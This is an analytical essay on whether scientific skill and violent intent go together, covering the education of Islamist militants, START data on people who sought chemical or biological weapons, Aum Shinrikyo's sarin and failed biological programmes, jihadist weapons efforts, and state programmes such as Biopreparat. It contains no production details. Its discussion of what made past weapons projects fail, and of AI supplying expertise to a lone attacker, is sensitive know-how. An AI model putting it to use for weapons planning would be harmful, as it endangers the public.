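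The result of the bet is weak evidence about malice. If the agencies had blamed a laboratory, Rees would have won because of an accident among trained researchers, which requires no intent to harm. As Pinker expected, there was no bioterror attack with a million casualties, but Rees thought of such an event as a rare extreme, so we can infer little about its probability from a few years without one.

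### If the technology became easy

Long training and the need for helpers protect the public only while the work is hard. If a tool cut years of study to weeks, impatient people could finish. If it replaced a team, nobody would be there to refuse. Kelly acknowledged this when he updated his essay, writing that AI might supply the expertise, and even the money, that a lone attacker would otherwise need from hundreds of people. He answers that society could use the same AI to identify and block such attackers. Someone would have to build that defence and keep it ahead of the attackers, whereas the difficulty of the work protected the public without any such effort.

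The effects of intelligence and of having more to lose do not depend on the technology in this way. A virologist would have the same character and the same career to protect however simple the work became, though a quicker project would be less risky because there would be less time for anyone to notice it. But intelligence and a career to protect restrain only the people who have them, so they would not restrain Amodei's AI-assisted loner.

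## How educated violent extremists are

People with more schooling and higher test scores commit less ordinary violent crime, but political violence does not follow the same pattern. Many members of violent movements went to university, and in some movements members were far more likely than their neighbours to have done so.

The best-known study of the subject is by Diego Gambetta, a sociologist, and Steffen Hertog, a political scientist. For their 2009 article, *Why are there so many Engineers among Islamic Radicals?*, they collected biographies of 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world and 265 Islamist extremists who had plotted or carried out attacks in the West. They later expanded both lists for a book, *Engineers of Jihad* (2016), which covers 497 violent Islamists from Muslim countries and 344 who were born or raised in the West, according to Youssef Cherif's review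 for the London School of Economics.

### University study and the missing biographies

Gambetta and Hertog could not find everyone's education. Sukkar (2022), in *Engineers Of Jihad*, a summary of the book for the website New Age Islam, gives the numbers behind its percentages. Of the 497 people from Muslim countries, 335 had a traceable education, and 231 of those had at least started university. That is the 69 per cent that summaries of the book usually quote. The share falls if the people with no traceable education had never been to university, and in the Western samples it falls a very long way:

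| Sample | People | Education found for | Some university, among those found | Some university, if nobody else had any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim countries, article | 404 | 284 | 69% | 49% |
| Muslim countries, book | 497 | 335 | 69% | 46% |
| West, article | 265 | 54 | 61% | 12% |
| West, book | 344 | 122 | 68% | 24% |

For the Muslim countries, the choice makes little difference to the conclusion. The 2009 article compares its militants with an enrolment rate of 12.2 per cent in Arab higher education in the 1980s, when a typical member of the sample, born in 1968, reached student age. Even the cautious figure of 49 per cent is four times that rate. The Carnegie Endowment (2009), summarising a talk by Hertog, reported that members of these groups were four times as likely as the general population to have a higher education. If the enrolment rate covers both sexes, it is too low a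 benchmark for a mostly male group. But even if no Arab women had been enrolled, the rate for men would have been about 24 per cent, about half the cautious figure.

This is evidence against claim (a), that skilled people are less often malicious than unskilled people, if a university education counts as skill and membership of a violent group counts as malice. The ratio *r* in the earlier formula would then be about 4, and the claim requires it to be below 1. But both measures are imperfect, because studying theology doesn't teach someone to make a weapon, and someone who joins an insurgency may not want to kill thousands of people.

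The biographies may also exaggerate the militants' education. Gambetta and Hertog acknowledge that their sources probably cover low-level members less fully, and those members may have had less schooling. By Sukkar's account, 38 of the 93 engineers in the book's main sample were leaders. An organisation with that many leaders among its engineers would be very top-heavy, so the sample probably overrepresents prominent people.

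Estimates of how educated Western jihadists were depend heavily on how one counts people with no reported education. Gambetta and Hertog thought most of them had no degree, because they saw no reason for the press to mention one plotter's studies and leave out another's. About a fifth of the article's Western sample had a criminal background, and all 38 people whose occupation was known but whose education was not had non-professional jobs. On this reading, Western jihadists were less educated than Westerners in general. Saman Fazeli, reviewing the book in the *American Journal of Islam and Society*, objects that this is the wrong comparison, because Muslims in the West have on average had less education than other people there. Gambetta and Hertog note in the book that the education of their Western sample broadly reflects that of the Muslim populations it came from, so by that comparison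 education made people neither more nor less likely to turn to violence.

The economists Alan Krueger and Jitka Maleckova made a similar comparison in *Education, Poverty and Terrorism* (2003), using data on 129 members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shiite movement, who had died in action, mostly in the 1980s. About 47 per cent had at least a secondary education, compared with 38 per cent of Lebanese people of similar age, and 28 per cent came from poor families, compared with 33 per cent. These differences are much smaller than those in Gambetta and Hertog's data, but they still count against claim (a). The sample is only a rough guide to terrorists in general, because it consists of fighters whom Hezbollah chose to commemorate, many of whom had fought an occupying army.

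### Many engineers, few scientists

Gambetta and Hertog's most famous result concerns the subjects that militants studied. Of the 497 people in the book's sample from Muslim countries, 207 had some university study and a known subject. Of those 207, 93 (44.9 per cent) had studied engineering. These engineers make up about 19 per cent of the full sample.

The AnthroLens blog post *No Other Discipline Produces as Many Terrorists...Is quite a headline* (2016), by an anthropologist who teaches engineering students, quotes a comparison the *Chronicle of Higher Education* drew from the book. Fewer than 12 per cent of male students in the 19 countries studied engineering. At that rate, at most 25 of the 207 militants would have been engineers. The actual number was nearly four times as high.

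Engineers are more overrepresented among militants when the comparison is with the whole population, though the size of the gap depends on how missing cases are treated. In the 2009 article, engineers made up about 3.5 per cent of working men in the countries concerned, or 2.1 per cent without Singapore, which has unusually many engineers. At least 78 of the 404 militants, about 19 per cent, were engineers. That is five and a half times the first benchmark and nine times the second, and Gambetta and Hertog give the figure of nine. Excluding militants whose education is unknown raises the engineers' share to 27 per cent and the multiples to about 8 and 13. At any of these multiples, only a tiny fraction of engineers become militants.

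Engineers also stand out in the West, where few militants had degrees. Hot Air's *Does engineering education breed terrorists?* (2016), quoting the same *Chronicle* article, reports 32 engineers among 71 extremists who were born or grew up in Western countries.

For biological weapons, however, training in medicine or science matters more than engineering. Of the book's 207 militants, 21 had studied medicine and 8 mathematics or science, together 14 per cent. According to the 2009 article, medicine, pharmacology and the basic sciences accounted for about 10 per cent of male students in Egypt and Jordan. Doctors and scientists therefore seem to have been only slightly more common among educated militants than among students generally. But because students of all kinds were over-represented among militants, doctors and scientists were still more likely to join than the average person.

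According to Gambetta and Hertog's *Engineers of Jihad*, the Egyptian sociologist Saad Eddin Ibrahim interviewed 34 imprisoned members of two militant groups in the 1970s, 29 of whom were graduates or students. The 25 whose subject he reported included nine engineers, seven doctors, five agronomists and two pharmacists, so more than half had trained in medicine or a life science. Such training evidently did not keep people out of violent groups, although most of these men could not have worked with a dangerous pathogen.

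The share of engineers varies with ideology. The 2009 article found no engineers among 17 members of West Germany's Red Army Faction with a known higher education, and one among 16 university-educated members of the Red Brigades and other Italian left-wing groups. Left-wing militants had often been to university, but mostly to study law, the humanities or the social sciences. Right-wing extremists were generally poorly educated, but six of the 29 graduates in a German and Austrian sample were engineers. Cherif reports that among Palestinians, engineers made up 38 per cent of fighters from the Islamist group Hamas but 11.7 per cent of those from the secular Fatah.

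This evidence supports only the weaker reading of claim (b), which is about people who already intend violence. Most militants were not engineers, and very few were scientists. The stronger reading, that educated people make up a smaller share of violent extremists than of the population, does not hold for the Muslim countries or the well-educated left-wing groups, but it may hold for the Western far right.

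### Blocked careers, cast of mind and recruitment

Gambetta and Hertog think two causes worked together in the Muslim world. Engineering and medicine were the most prestigious degrees, so they attracted ambitious students. From the 1970s, and especially after oil prices collapsed in the 1980s, many graduates found that the careers they expected did not exist, or that jobs went to people with connections. Saudi Arabia provides a test of this explanation, because its economy could absorb its engineers. Gambetta and Hertog found only two engineers among 20 Saudi militants with some higher education.

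A degree raises expectations, and a graduate whose career never comes has a grievance and little to protect. This explanation reverses the argument that a skilled person has a career to lose. It does not explain why doctors, whose prospects were also poor, appeared more often in peaceful Islamist movements, or why engineers in the West, whose job prospects were better, appeared among militants there.

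Gambetta and Hertog therefore argue that mindset also matters. They told Good Authority, a political science site, that engineering graduates in surveys score higher on average for disgust, preference for their own group over outsiders, and desire for structure and unambiguous answers. Researchers have linked all three traits to right-wing attitudes. The 2009 article relied on less direct evidence. In a 1984 survey of American academics, 46 per cent of the male engineers were both conservative and religious, and the odds of being both were about seven times higher for engineers than for social scientists. The subjects ranked the same way among students in their first two years, which suggests that engineering attracts people with these views rather than instilling them.

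Findings about American professors may not apply to Egyptian militants. Fazeli doubts that a degree reveals personality in the Middle East, where family expectations and social class heavily influence what people study. He suggests that some of the engineers in the sample may have had the temperament of poets. This is a reasonable objection to the psychological explanation, but it doesn't change the number of engineers in the sample.

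The need for bomb-makers does not seem to explain the number of engineers in violent groups. Gambetta and Hertog found no evidence that groups chose recruits for technical skill, and personal trust seems to have mattered more. Only 15 per cent of the engineers whose role they could identify made bombs, and engineers were no more likely than other graduates to do technical work. In Hamas, many engineers held senior management posts. Most attacks used simple technology, for which a car mechanic or former soldier was as well prepared as an engineer. Groups with few graduates, such as the Irish Republican Army, also became skilled at making bombs.

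This is a strong case against the idea that groups recruit people for bomb-making, but a weaker one against the idea that they generally prefer educated members. The 2009 article reports that al-Qaeda's constitution, from the late 1980s, said members should ideally have a college degree. The article also cites a British intelligence dossier about recruiters who looked on campuses for people with technical and professional qualifications.

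Such a preference would distort any estimate of how willing educated people are to join. Suppose that 1,000 people volunteer for a group and 200 of them are graduates, the same share as in the population. Graduates are then as willing to join as everyone else. If the group has 100 places and gives half of them to graduates, a researcher who sees only the members will conclude that graduates are unusually drawn to violence. Some of the fourfold excess in the Muslim countries may have arisen in this way. Gambetta and Hertog had no list of rejected volunteers, so they could not measure how much.

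### Whether education makes attackers more lethal

In *Human Capital and the Productivity of Suicide Bombers* (2007), the economists Efraim Benmelech and Claude Berrebi analysed 148 Palestinian suicide bombers who attacked Israeli targets between 2000 and 2005. Older and better-educated bombers received more important targets, which suggests that organisations assigned attackers partly by ability. These bombers also failed less often and caused more casualties. A suicide bombing requires little scientific knowledge, so education probably helped by making attackers more composed, more careful or better at passing unnoticed. Some of the extra deaths must also be due to the choice of targets, since an organisation that sends its best people to crowded places will see them kill more.

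Benmelech and Berrebi's result suggests that education can be useful even for simple attacks, not only for the difficult ones Amodei had in mind. Groups may therefore have a reason to prefer graduates long before they attempt anything like a biological weapon.

A movement's level of education is a poor predictor of how destructive it is. The 2009 article casts doubt on the idea that movements with many engineers have been more destructive than others, citing the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka, the Basque separatists of ETA and the Saudi insurgents. Money, explosives and safe territory can easily matter more than members' schooling. This does not bear directly on claim (d), that skilled organisations have better intentions, because it concerns what groups managed to do, not what they wanted.

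### People who seek chemical or biological weapons

The National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism (START), a research centre at the University of Maryland, keeps a database of people who have pursued or used such weapons outside state programmes. In *Anatomizing Chemical and Biological Non-State Adversaries*, Ackerman, Bale and colleagues (2014) drew 426 named people from it. Of the 74 whose education was known, 73 per cent had some higher education and 45 per cent had at least entered a postgraduate programme.

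A later version also covers radiological and nuclear materials. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, counts 541 people between 1932 and 2024:

| Highest level of education | People |
|---|---|
| Less than high school | 5 |
| High school | 38 |
| Some undergraduate study | 51 |
| Some postgraduate study | 54 |
| Unknown | 393 |

Of the 148 people with a known education, 71 per cent had been to university and 36 per cent had done some postgraduate study. Medicine, including pharmacology, was the most common field, and many had degrees in microbiology or chemical engineering. These figures may overstate the whole group's education, because a newspaper is more likely to mention a poisoner's doctorate than the absence of one. If none of the other 393 people, whose education is unknown, had any postgraduate study, the share would be 10 per cent, somewhat below the roughly one in seven American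 adults who have an advanced degree. The data are therefore compatible with a group far better educated than the public and with one of ordinary education.

Binder judges that these people generally lack significant chemical or biological skills or experience. This is consistent with the figures on degrees, because a few years of studying pharmacy or medicine provide little of the tacit knowledge that weapons work requires. Groups can also divide the labour. In the 2014 data, only 20 per cent of people helped to produce a weapon, while 59 per cent had a logistical role.

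The deadliest individuals were not the most educated. Binder identifies 12 people who each carried out a plot that killed at least five others, for 203 deaths in all. All 12 had criminal rather than ideological motives. Only one was known to have an advanced education, and Binder judges the rest unlikely to have had one. They killed an average of 17 people each, far short of the mass harm that Amodei fears, so the cases show how much harm people could do without scientific skill but leave open how much a skilled person might do.

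START's data cannot be used to test claim (c), that among people who pursue dangerous technologies, the more skilled have better intentions. The database leaves out everyone with a legitimate purpose, so it has no well-meaning people to compare with the malicious ones. It does include at least 54 people with some postgraduate training who sought these weapons, so such training is not proof of good intent.

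The 2014 report's evidence on claim (d) is a statistical analysis of 580 violent organisations active between 1998 and 2007. Groups that had killed more people were more likely to pursue or use chemical or biological weapons. This is the opposite of what the claim predicts if past killing is a sign of capability. But Ackerman and colleagues also treat past killing as a sign of willingness to kill, so it cannot be used to show how capability and willingness are related.

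To find what distinguishes extremists who pursue chemical or biological agents from other extremists, Guarrieri and Meisel compared decision-makers in START's database with a sample of people who had radicalised in the United States. Education made no detectable difference, whether they treated it as a scale or compared each level with high school or less. Older people, jobless people and students were more likely to pursue such agents. Extremists devoted to a single issue were more likely to do so than Islamists, the far right or the far left.

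Everyone in the comparison was already an extremist, so the result cannot be used to tell whether education makes extremism more or less common. In a hypothetical country with a million graduates and a million other adults, if 100 graduates and 400 others became extremists, and 2 per cent of each group of extremists then pursued a biological weapon, two graduates and eight others would do so. A study of extremists would find no effect of education, because the rate is 2 per cent in both groups, but graduates in the country as a whole would be a quarter as likely as other adults to pursue such a weapon. If 400 graduates and 100 others became extremists instead, the study would still find no effect, but graduates would be four times as likely as other adults to pursue one. The finding is therefore compatible with both claim (a) and its opposite.

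Guarrieri and Meisel describe their sample of cases as small, so the study could also have missed a substantial effect within its own population. For illustration, suppose there were 40 cases, half of them graduates, and that half of a very large comparison group were also graduates. The 95 per cent interval for the true share of graduates among such cases would run from about 35 to 65 per cent. Graduate extremists could then be anything from half as likely to nearly twice as likely as other extremists to seek these weapons.

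## How a group can join skill to malice: Aum Shinrikyo and jihadist programmes

In a group, ability and malice can come from different people, whereas the evidence so far concerns both traits in one person. A leader with no scientific training can recruit scientists who join for reasons unrelated to violence, bind them to the group and then tell them what to make.

The size of the group also matters. Suppose that one adult in 1,000 has the training a weapons project needs. A group of 10,000 people that resembles the population will have about ten such members. If trained people are ten times less likely than others to join, a group of that size will still have one on average, and a 63 per cent chance of having at least one. A cell of 12 people has only about a 1 per cent chance, even if trained people are as willing to join as others. A negative correlation between skill and willingness to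 join is therefore weak protection against a large movement.

### From a yoga class to the Tokyo subway

Much of what outsiders know about Aum Shinrikyo's weapons work comes from one investigation. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, and six colleagues interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) sets out the results. Philipp Bleek, a nonproliferation scholar who worked on the early stages of the project, drew on the same research for a shorter account, *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. The two works are not independent, and both rely on the memories of people who took part in the crimes.

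Shoko Asahara, a partially blind practitioner of acupuncture and Chinese medicine, founded a yoga and meditation group in Tokyo in 1984 with 15 followers, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*. By 1985 he was predicting an apocalypse that he and his followers could avert. He later taught that it was inevitable and that only they would survive, and finally that they should bring it about. The group had about 4,000 members by 1989 and about 10,000 in Japan by 1995. *Aum Shinri-kyo and Related Controversies*, from CESNUR, a centre that studies new religions, reports another 30,000 in Russia. Aum also controlled about two dozen properties and had offices in the United States, Germany and Russia.

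Aum's first crime was concealing an accidental death. In late 1988 a follower named Majima drowned during a ritual exercise, and Asahara, who feared the attention of the authorities, had the body burned in secret. Early the next year Majima's friend Taguchi tried to leave, and members killed him to keep the death hidden. On 4 November 1989 members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who was helping people with complaints against the cult, along with his wife and their one-year-old son. Until then, the group had directed its abuses at its own members, according to a paper published by the International Cultic Studies Association (ICSA).

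Roughly a dozen members of the inner circle personally carried out Aum's crimes, from these killings to the later chemical and biological attacks. They were about one in 800 of Aum's Japanese members in 1995. Ordinary members staffed the weapons facilities, but Bleek thinks many did not know what the facilities were for. Danzig and colleagues found that Asahara used several people for each crime and that they watched one another.

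Kevin Kelly sees a safeguard in plots that need many helpers, but this arrangement weakened it because Aum's helpers did not decide independently whether to refuse. Each crime made the next one easier to accept, and anyone who went to the police would have had to confess to the earlier ones. The helpers also knew that the group had killed Taguchi.

In 1990 Asahara and his followers ran for parliament. The campaign cost about $7 million, and Asahara won 1,783 of about 500,000 votes. Bleek thinks this humiliation probably changed the cult's aim from surviving the apocalypse to starting it. The defeat can't explain why Aum became violent, since members had already murdered four people, but the cult's targets changed. That year members tried to attack US naval bases, the parliament and a rival religious group with a biological agent. Nobody fell ill, and the police did not notice the attacks.

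Police actions interrupted the weapons work several times, according to Danzig and colleagues. When officers arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase in the autumn of 1990, for example, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. It resumed the work in 1992. In June 1994 members released sarin in Matsumoto, killing eight people, according to *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, a page from Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency.

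On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on five Tokyo subway trains. The attack killed 14 people and injured more than 6,000, according to Jiji Press's *Tokyo Sarin Attack Victims Remembered on 31st Anniversary* (2026). Many older accounts give 13 deaths because the last victim died of the after-effects in 2020, according to iNFOnews's *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing* (2025). The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton told the Buddhist magazine Tricycle that the group improvised the subway attack after learning of a coming police raid. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, had planned a far larger attack for November, which Lifton believes could have killed hundreds of thousands of people.

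### The scientists and their reasons

Four of the men closest to Aum's weapons work had trained in science or medicine. Hideo Murai had studied astrophysics, Masami Tsuchiya had a master's degree in chemistry, Tomomasa Nakagawa was a medical doctor, and Seiichi Endo had studied veterinary medicine and then virology.

Danzig and colleagues report that Nakagawa and Tsuchiya joined Aum looking for an explanation of altered states of mind, and that Murai joined after losing interest in his research at a company. These reasons had little to do with weapons. A chapter of *The Risk of Skilled Scientist Radicalization and Emerging Biological Warfare Threats*, a book from a 2016 NATO workshop, describes how Aum recruited scientists by offering them a sense of belonging, special privileges and a promise of unlimited research funds. The chapter links this appeal to unemployment and disillusionment among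 new science graduates. That explanation fits the blocked careers of the engineers Gambetta and Hertog studied, but it doesn't fit Murai, who had a research job.

Asahara then worked to strengthen the loyalty of those who had joined. After the killings of 1989, the cult shut Nakagawa away alone for a month with Asahara's sermons, and Nakagawa said that this deepened his trust. But in a 2016 article written on death row, he called Asahara a "criminal" who had turned a religious group into one that made chemical weapons and committed murder, according to Japan Today's *Ex-Aum cult member on death row calls founder 'criminal' in memoir* (2016).

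A condemned man has reason to blame his leader, so his account deserves somewhat less weight. Still, Aum began as a peaceful group, and a check on these scientists' intentions when they joined might well have found nothing wrong. By the time they were helping to make sarin, their intentions were no longer benign, whatever religious meaning they gave to the work. Amodei mistakenly calls Endo the cult's leader, which hides this change by making Aum look like the project of one malicious virologist.

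### A virologist outside his field and a chemist in his own

Aum's biological attacks harmed no one, as far as investigators know, while its two main sarin attacks killed 22 people. The same leader ordered both kinds of attack, and the cult spent millions of dollars on its weapons.

Endo, a virologist, ran the biological programme, but the agents Asahara wanted came from bacteria. Growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", as Danzig put it in Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), and Endo lacked it. He owed his rank to religious merit and success at raising money. Tsuchiya, who was working in his own subject, had little power.

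Asahara also gave orders before his followers had the expertise to carry them out. While planning the lawyer's murder, he asked his disciples what the most potent poison was, and one named a toxin. After the election he ordered them to acquire it. Bleek attributes the revival of the biological programme in 1992 to Asahara's whims, and judges one of its technical aims almost certainly beyond the members' abilities. Science fiction attracted the members as much as science did. They were fascinated by plasma guns and giant mirrors in space, and several visited the archive of the inventor Nikola Tesla in Serbia to look for earthquake machines.

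Aum Shinrikyo did little to check whether its biological weapons worked. In 1990 a test on mice showed no effect, and members who were accidentally exposed stayed healthy, but the group went ahead with its attacks. In 1993 it began large-scale production again, without evidence that its agent was harmful. Senior members exaggerated the progress of their projects to please Asahara. After repeated failures, he concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

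The difference in staff is only one possible reason why the sarin worked and the biological agents didn't. Danzig also thinks the subjects differ, because a trained chemist can get further with written instructions than someone learning to grow bacteria. We can't tell from Aum's case which reason mattered more, since the cult never put an experienced bacteriologist in charge. But the cult members' obedience doesn't fully explain the biological failure, because the chemists worked for the same leader under the same discipline.

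### Obedience and competence

A cult may be poorly suited to developing a mass-casualty biological weapon. Rosenau (2001) suggested in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* that a paranoid, fantasy-prone and sometimes violent atmosphere prevents the sound scientific judgement such a weapon requires. Danzig and colleagues likewise found that second opinions were hard to get in Aum.

Suppose a project's plan contains five serious mistakes, and each colleague who feels free to speak has an even chance of noticing any one of them and getting it corrected. Three such colleagues would together catch all five about half the time (0.875^5), while one alone would do so only 3 per cent of the time. In a group that punishes contradiction, nobody feels free to speak, so hiring more scientists doesn't help catch the mistakes.

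Obedience also helped Aum. It kept the murders secret, and it kept people working after failures that might have ended an ordinary project. Danzig found it striking that the cult "kept coming back" to biological weapons. It is hard for a leader to get honest reports without weakening this obedience, because a member who can safely say that an experiment has failed may also feel able to say that the attack is wrong.

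Bleek warns against taking comfort from Aum's record. He thinks its failures had as much to do with bungling as with the difficulty of the work, and that future groups may be less inept. He also acknowledges that Aum would have faced many more obstacles after the ones that stopped it, so better management alone might not have been enough. Danzig compares the danger from cults to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty. If each cult that tried had one chance in 50 of succeeding, there would be about an even chance of at least one success in 35 attempts.

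Aum is a single and very strange case, so it is uncertain how often other groups could avoid its mistakes. The leader of a violent organisation could demand absolute loyalty to the goal and still allow argument about the methods, though Asahara did not.

### Scientists in al-Qaeda and Islamic State

Al-Qaeda was more open to argument than Aum. Its leaders disagreed about whether to use weapons of mass destruction at all, and the head of its poisons project thought nuclear and biological weapons a waste of time. Its founder, Osama bin Laden, described such weapons mostly as a deterrent or a means of retaliation. Rueben Dass's *Jihadists' Use and Pursuit of Weapons of Mass Destruction* compares al-Qaeda's programmes with those of Islamic State, the group that later seized large parts of Iraq and Syria. The people below are among those he names.

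| Person | Training | Part in the weapons work |
|---|---|---|
| **Al-Qaeda** | | |
| Muhammad Bayazid | Physics | Managed bin Laden's businesses in Sudan and set up front companies |
| Mubarak al-Duri | Agronomy | Worked with Bayazid on the same businesses |
| Abdur Rauf Ahmed | Microbiology | Began the anthrax programme in 1999, without success |
| Yazid Sufaat | Biochemistry | Took over the anthrax programme until October 2001 |
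| Midhat Mursi al-Sayyid, known as Abu Khabab | Chemical engineering | Ran the poisons project |
| **Islamic State and its predecessors** | | |
| Saad al-Hiyali | Engineering | Trained engineers and recruited specialists |
| Abu Saad al-Masri | Physics and engineering | Led the chemical programme |
| Salih al-Sabawi | Engineering | Led the chemical programme after working in Saddam Hussein's |
| Suleiman al-Afari | Geology | Supervised production in Mosul |

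None of al-Qaeda's projects produced a working weapon of mass destruction. Its nuclear effort never got beyond trying to buy material. The poisons project had a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, and the camp where Abu Khabab worked had four or five trainees at a time. The group had 48 recorded incidents between 1990 and 2017, most commonly plots, and never successfully used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agent in an attack.

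Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's deputy leader and a trained doctor, brought Sufaat into the anthrax programme after Ahmed had failed. The American-led invasion of Afghanistan ended the work before Sufaat had obtained a harmful strain. He tried to revive it in Indonesia and sought help from a man at a microbiology institute, a relative of the militant who had introduced him to Zawahiri, but the man refused. This is the kind of resistance Kelly had in mind. Sufaat had no hold over the man like the one Asahara had over his inner circle.

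Other scientists were more willing. In 2001 a charity founded by Pakistani nuclear scientists offered to help al-Qaeda develop biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. One of the founders, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, met bin Laden and Zawahiri, and by his own account told them that the material they had could not produce a nuclear explosion. After a warning from the CIA, Pakistani intelligence officers questioned the scientists, who denied everything. The officers allegedly treated them with deference because they were scientists who had served the nation. If so, their standing protected them from the scrutiny the case called for.

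Islamic State got further, at least with chemical weapons, carrying out 76 chemical attacks in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2017. Its weapons were cruder than a state's, and Dass found no evidence that the group had its own nuclear or biological programme. The journalist Joby Warrick described the chemical programme as "ambitious and amateurish" and often mismanaged.

This result is surprising given the preface to the NATO workshop book, which describes al-Qaeda as valuing merit and rigorous training, and Islamic State as giving equal opportunities to skilled and unskilled jihadists. On that description, al-Qaeda should have made the better weapons. According to Dass, both groups failed to carry out large-scale attacks mainly because they lacked technical ability and had difficulty getting materials. Islamic State had less trouble with both because it held territory, including the laboratories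 of Mosul and the people who worked in them. Al-Qaeda's tolerance of disagreement did not make up for its tiny budget and the loss of its camps.

The number of scientists who worked for Islamic State is unclear. The group appealed for more through a Telegram channel called "Islamic State Scientists and Engineers", and reports described recruits from Chechnya and Southeast Asia. A doctoral student in India reportedly sent research to the group's scientists in Mosul.

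Al-Afari was a geologist at an Iraqi government ministry in Mosul, and he did not belong to Islamic State when it captured the city. The group offered him a post supervising chemical weapons production, and he accepted because he was afraid of losing his job. "They had become the government and we now worked for them," he said. Because Islamic State had taken over his employer, it did not need to isolate him or implicate him in a murder first, as Aum might have done.

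## Why skilled scientists build weapons for states

States have put far more trained people to work on weapons of mass destruction than any terrorist group has, because an established government already employs many of its country's scientists, writes the laws they work under and can tell them that an enemy leaves it no choice but to build the weapons. Islamic State, by contrast, had to capture a city before it could give orders to a geologist at an Iraqi ministry.

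| Programme | Years | People employed | Official reason for the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's Unit 731 | 1936–1945 | About 3,000 at its main site | Protecting the army from epidemics |
| Manhattan Project | 1942–1946 | About 130,000 | Germany might build an atomic bomb first |
| Soviet biological programme after the 1972 treaty | Early 1970s–1992 | About 60,000 at its peak | The United States was secretly doing the same |
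| South Africa's Project Coast | 1981–about 1993 | Roughly 200 | Soviet-backed forces in Angola might use chemical weapons |

These estimates include guards, builders and clerks. Even if only one in ten people in the Soviet programme had scientific training, that would be 6,000 people, while Aum Shinrikyo had only a handful of scientists at the centre of its weapons work. Most of the Soviet scientists would probably never have attacked anyone on their own initiative.

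### An enemy who might have the weapon first

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos in January 1944. He had always thought it "abhorrent" to use his knowledge to make an atomic bomb, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*. In *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, a 1989 conversation with the historian Martin Sherwin published by the museum, he said that fear of a German bomb was his only reason for working on an Allied one.

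Soviet scientists heard a similar argument about the United States. Kanatjan Alibekov was a military doctor who rose to second-in-command of Biopreparat, the nominally civilian agency that ran much of the Soviet programme. In his memoir *Biohazard* (1999), published under the name Ken Alibek, he writes that when he joined in 1975, a security officer told him both countries had signed a treaty banning biological weapons but the Americans were lying. Alibekov believed him. But President Richard Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and the Soviet Union expanded its own after signing the treaty in 1972.

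Rotblat's fear was reasonable and Alibek's was mistaken, but neither man could have known this from his laboratory. In December 1991 Alibek toured former American weapons sites and, by his account, found no offensive programme. He resigned within weeks and moved to the United States in 1992. The visit probably influenced him, but the Soviet Union's collapse that month also gave him reasons to leave.

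South Africa's white minority government had some grounds to fear chemical weapons in Angola, where its troops were fighting Soviet-backed forces. But Schalk van Rensburg, who worked at Project Coast's biological laboratory, told the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission in 1998 about work that had nothing to do with protecting soldiers from a chemical attack. He said the most frequent request was for ways to kill individuals and make the deaths look natural, and he described research into reducing the fertility of Black people.

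Unit 731 publicly presented its work as defensive. Its official name referred to epidemic prevention and water purification, and it did some of both. It also attacked Chinese cities with disease and, according to testimony at a Soviet trial in 1949, killed at least 3,000 prisoners in experiments. Its founder and commander, Shiro Ishii, was an army doctor with a doctorate from Kyoto. Peter Williams and David Wallace report in their history *Unit 731* (1989) that he told his doctors the work was the opposite of a doctor's mission and might cause them anguish. He asked them to do it anyway, for the thrill of discovery and of building a powerful weapon against the enemy.

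### Secrecy, careers and fear

A state can also divide the work so that few people have to decide whether it is right. Most employees of the Manhattan Project did not know that they were helping to build a bomb until one destroyed Hiroshima. Biopreparat had layers of cover stories, and a junior employee might hear only about vaccines or defence. Project Coast worked through front companies that looked like private businesses, and its head, the cardiologist Wouter Basson, was one of the few people who understood all of it.

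The Soviet biological weapons programme is a severe test of Kevin Kelly's argument that a project with many helpers will meet resistance. Biopreparat dates from about 1974, and no senior insider exposed the programme to the West until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. If the programme employed an average of 30,000 people over those 15 years, or 450,000 person-years, each employee's yearly chance of speaking out would have to be about 1.5 in a million for there to be even odds that nobody did. If only one employee in 100 understood the purpose of the work, the yearly chance for each of them would be about 1.5 in 10,000.

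Both figures are tiny, but they do not measure approval, because the security services watched these employees closely and few could travel abroad. Western governments also had evidence from other sources. An accidental release from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people in 1979, and in a January 1984 report to Congress, the United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty. Still, the tens of thousands of people who might have objected did not stop the programme.

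Ambition was another reason to take part. Alibek describes rapid promotion and privileges that ordinary Soviet doctors did not have. In South Africa, some directors of the front companies made a lot of money when the government privatised the companies. Many of Ishii's colleagues had successful medical careers after the war, because the United States gave them immunity from prosecution in exchange for their data. In all these cases, having a career to lose was a reason to cooperate. Amodei counts a career among the things that restrain a virologist, but it restrains scientists only from acts that their employer or the law would punish.

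Some scientists had little choice. In the 1930s the Soviet secret police forced imprisoned microbiologists to work on weapons. Hisato Yoshimura, a physiologist who ran Unit 731's frostbite experiments on prisoners, wrote in a memoir that he went to Manchuria unwillingly in 1938, after his professor at Kyoto threatened to expel him from the department. He had reason to present himself as reluctant, and even if his account is true, the threat was only to his position. It does not explain why he experimented on prisoners once he arrived.

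### The physicist who left Los Alamos

In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, the military head of the Manhattan Project, said over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an American ally. Rotblat was shocked, as he recalls in the *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his essay about leaving the project. Conversations with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who foresaw a nuclear arms race, added to his doubts. But he stayed until late 1944, when it became clear that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

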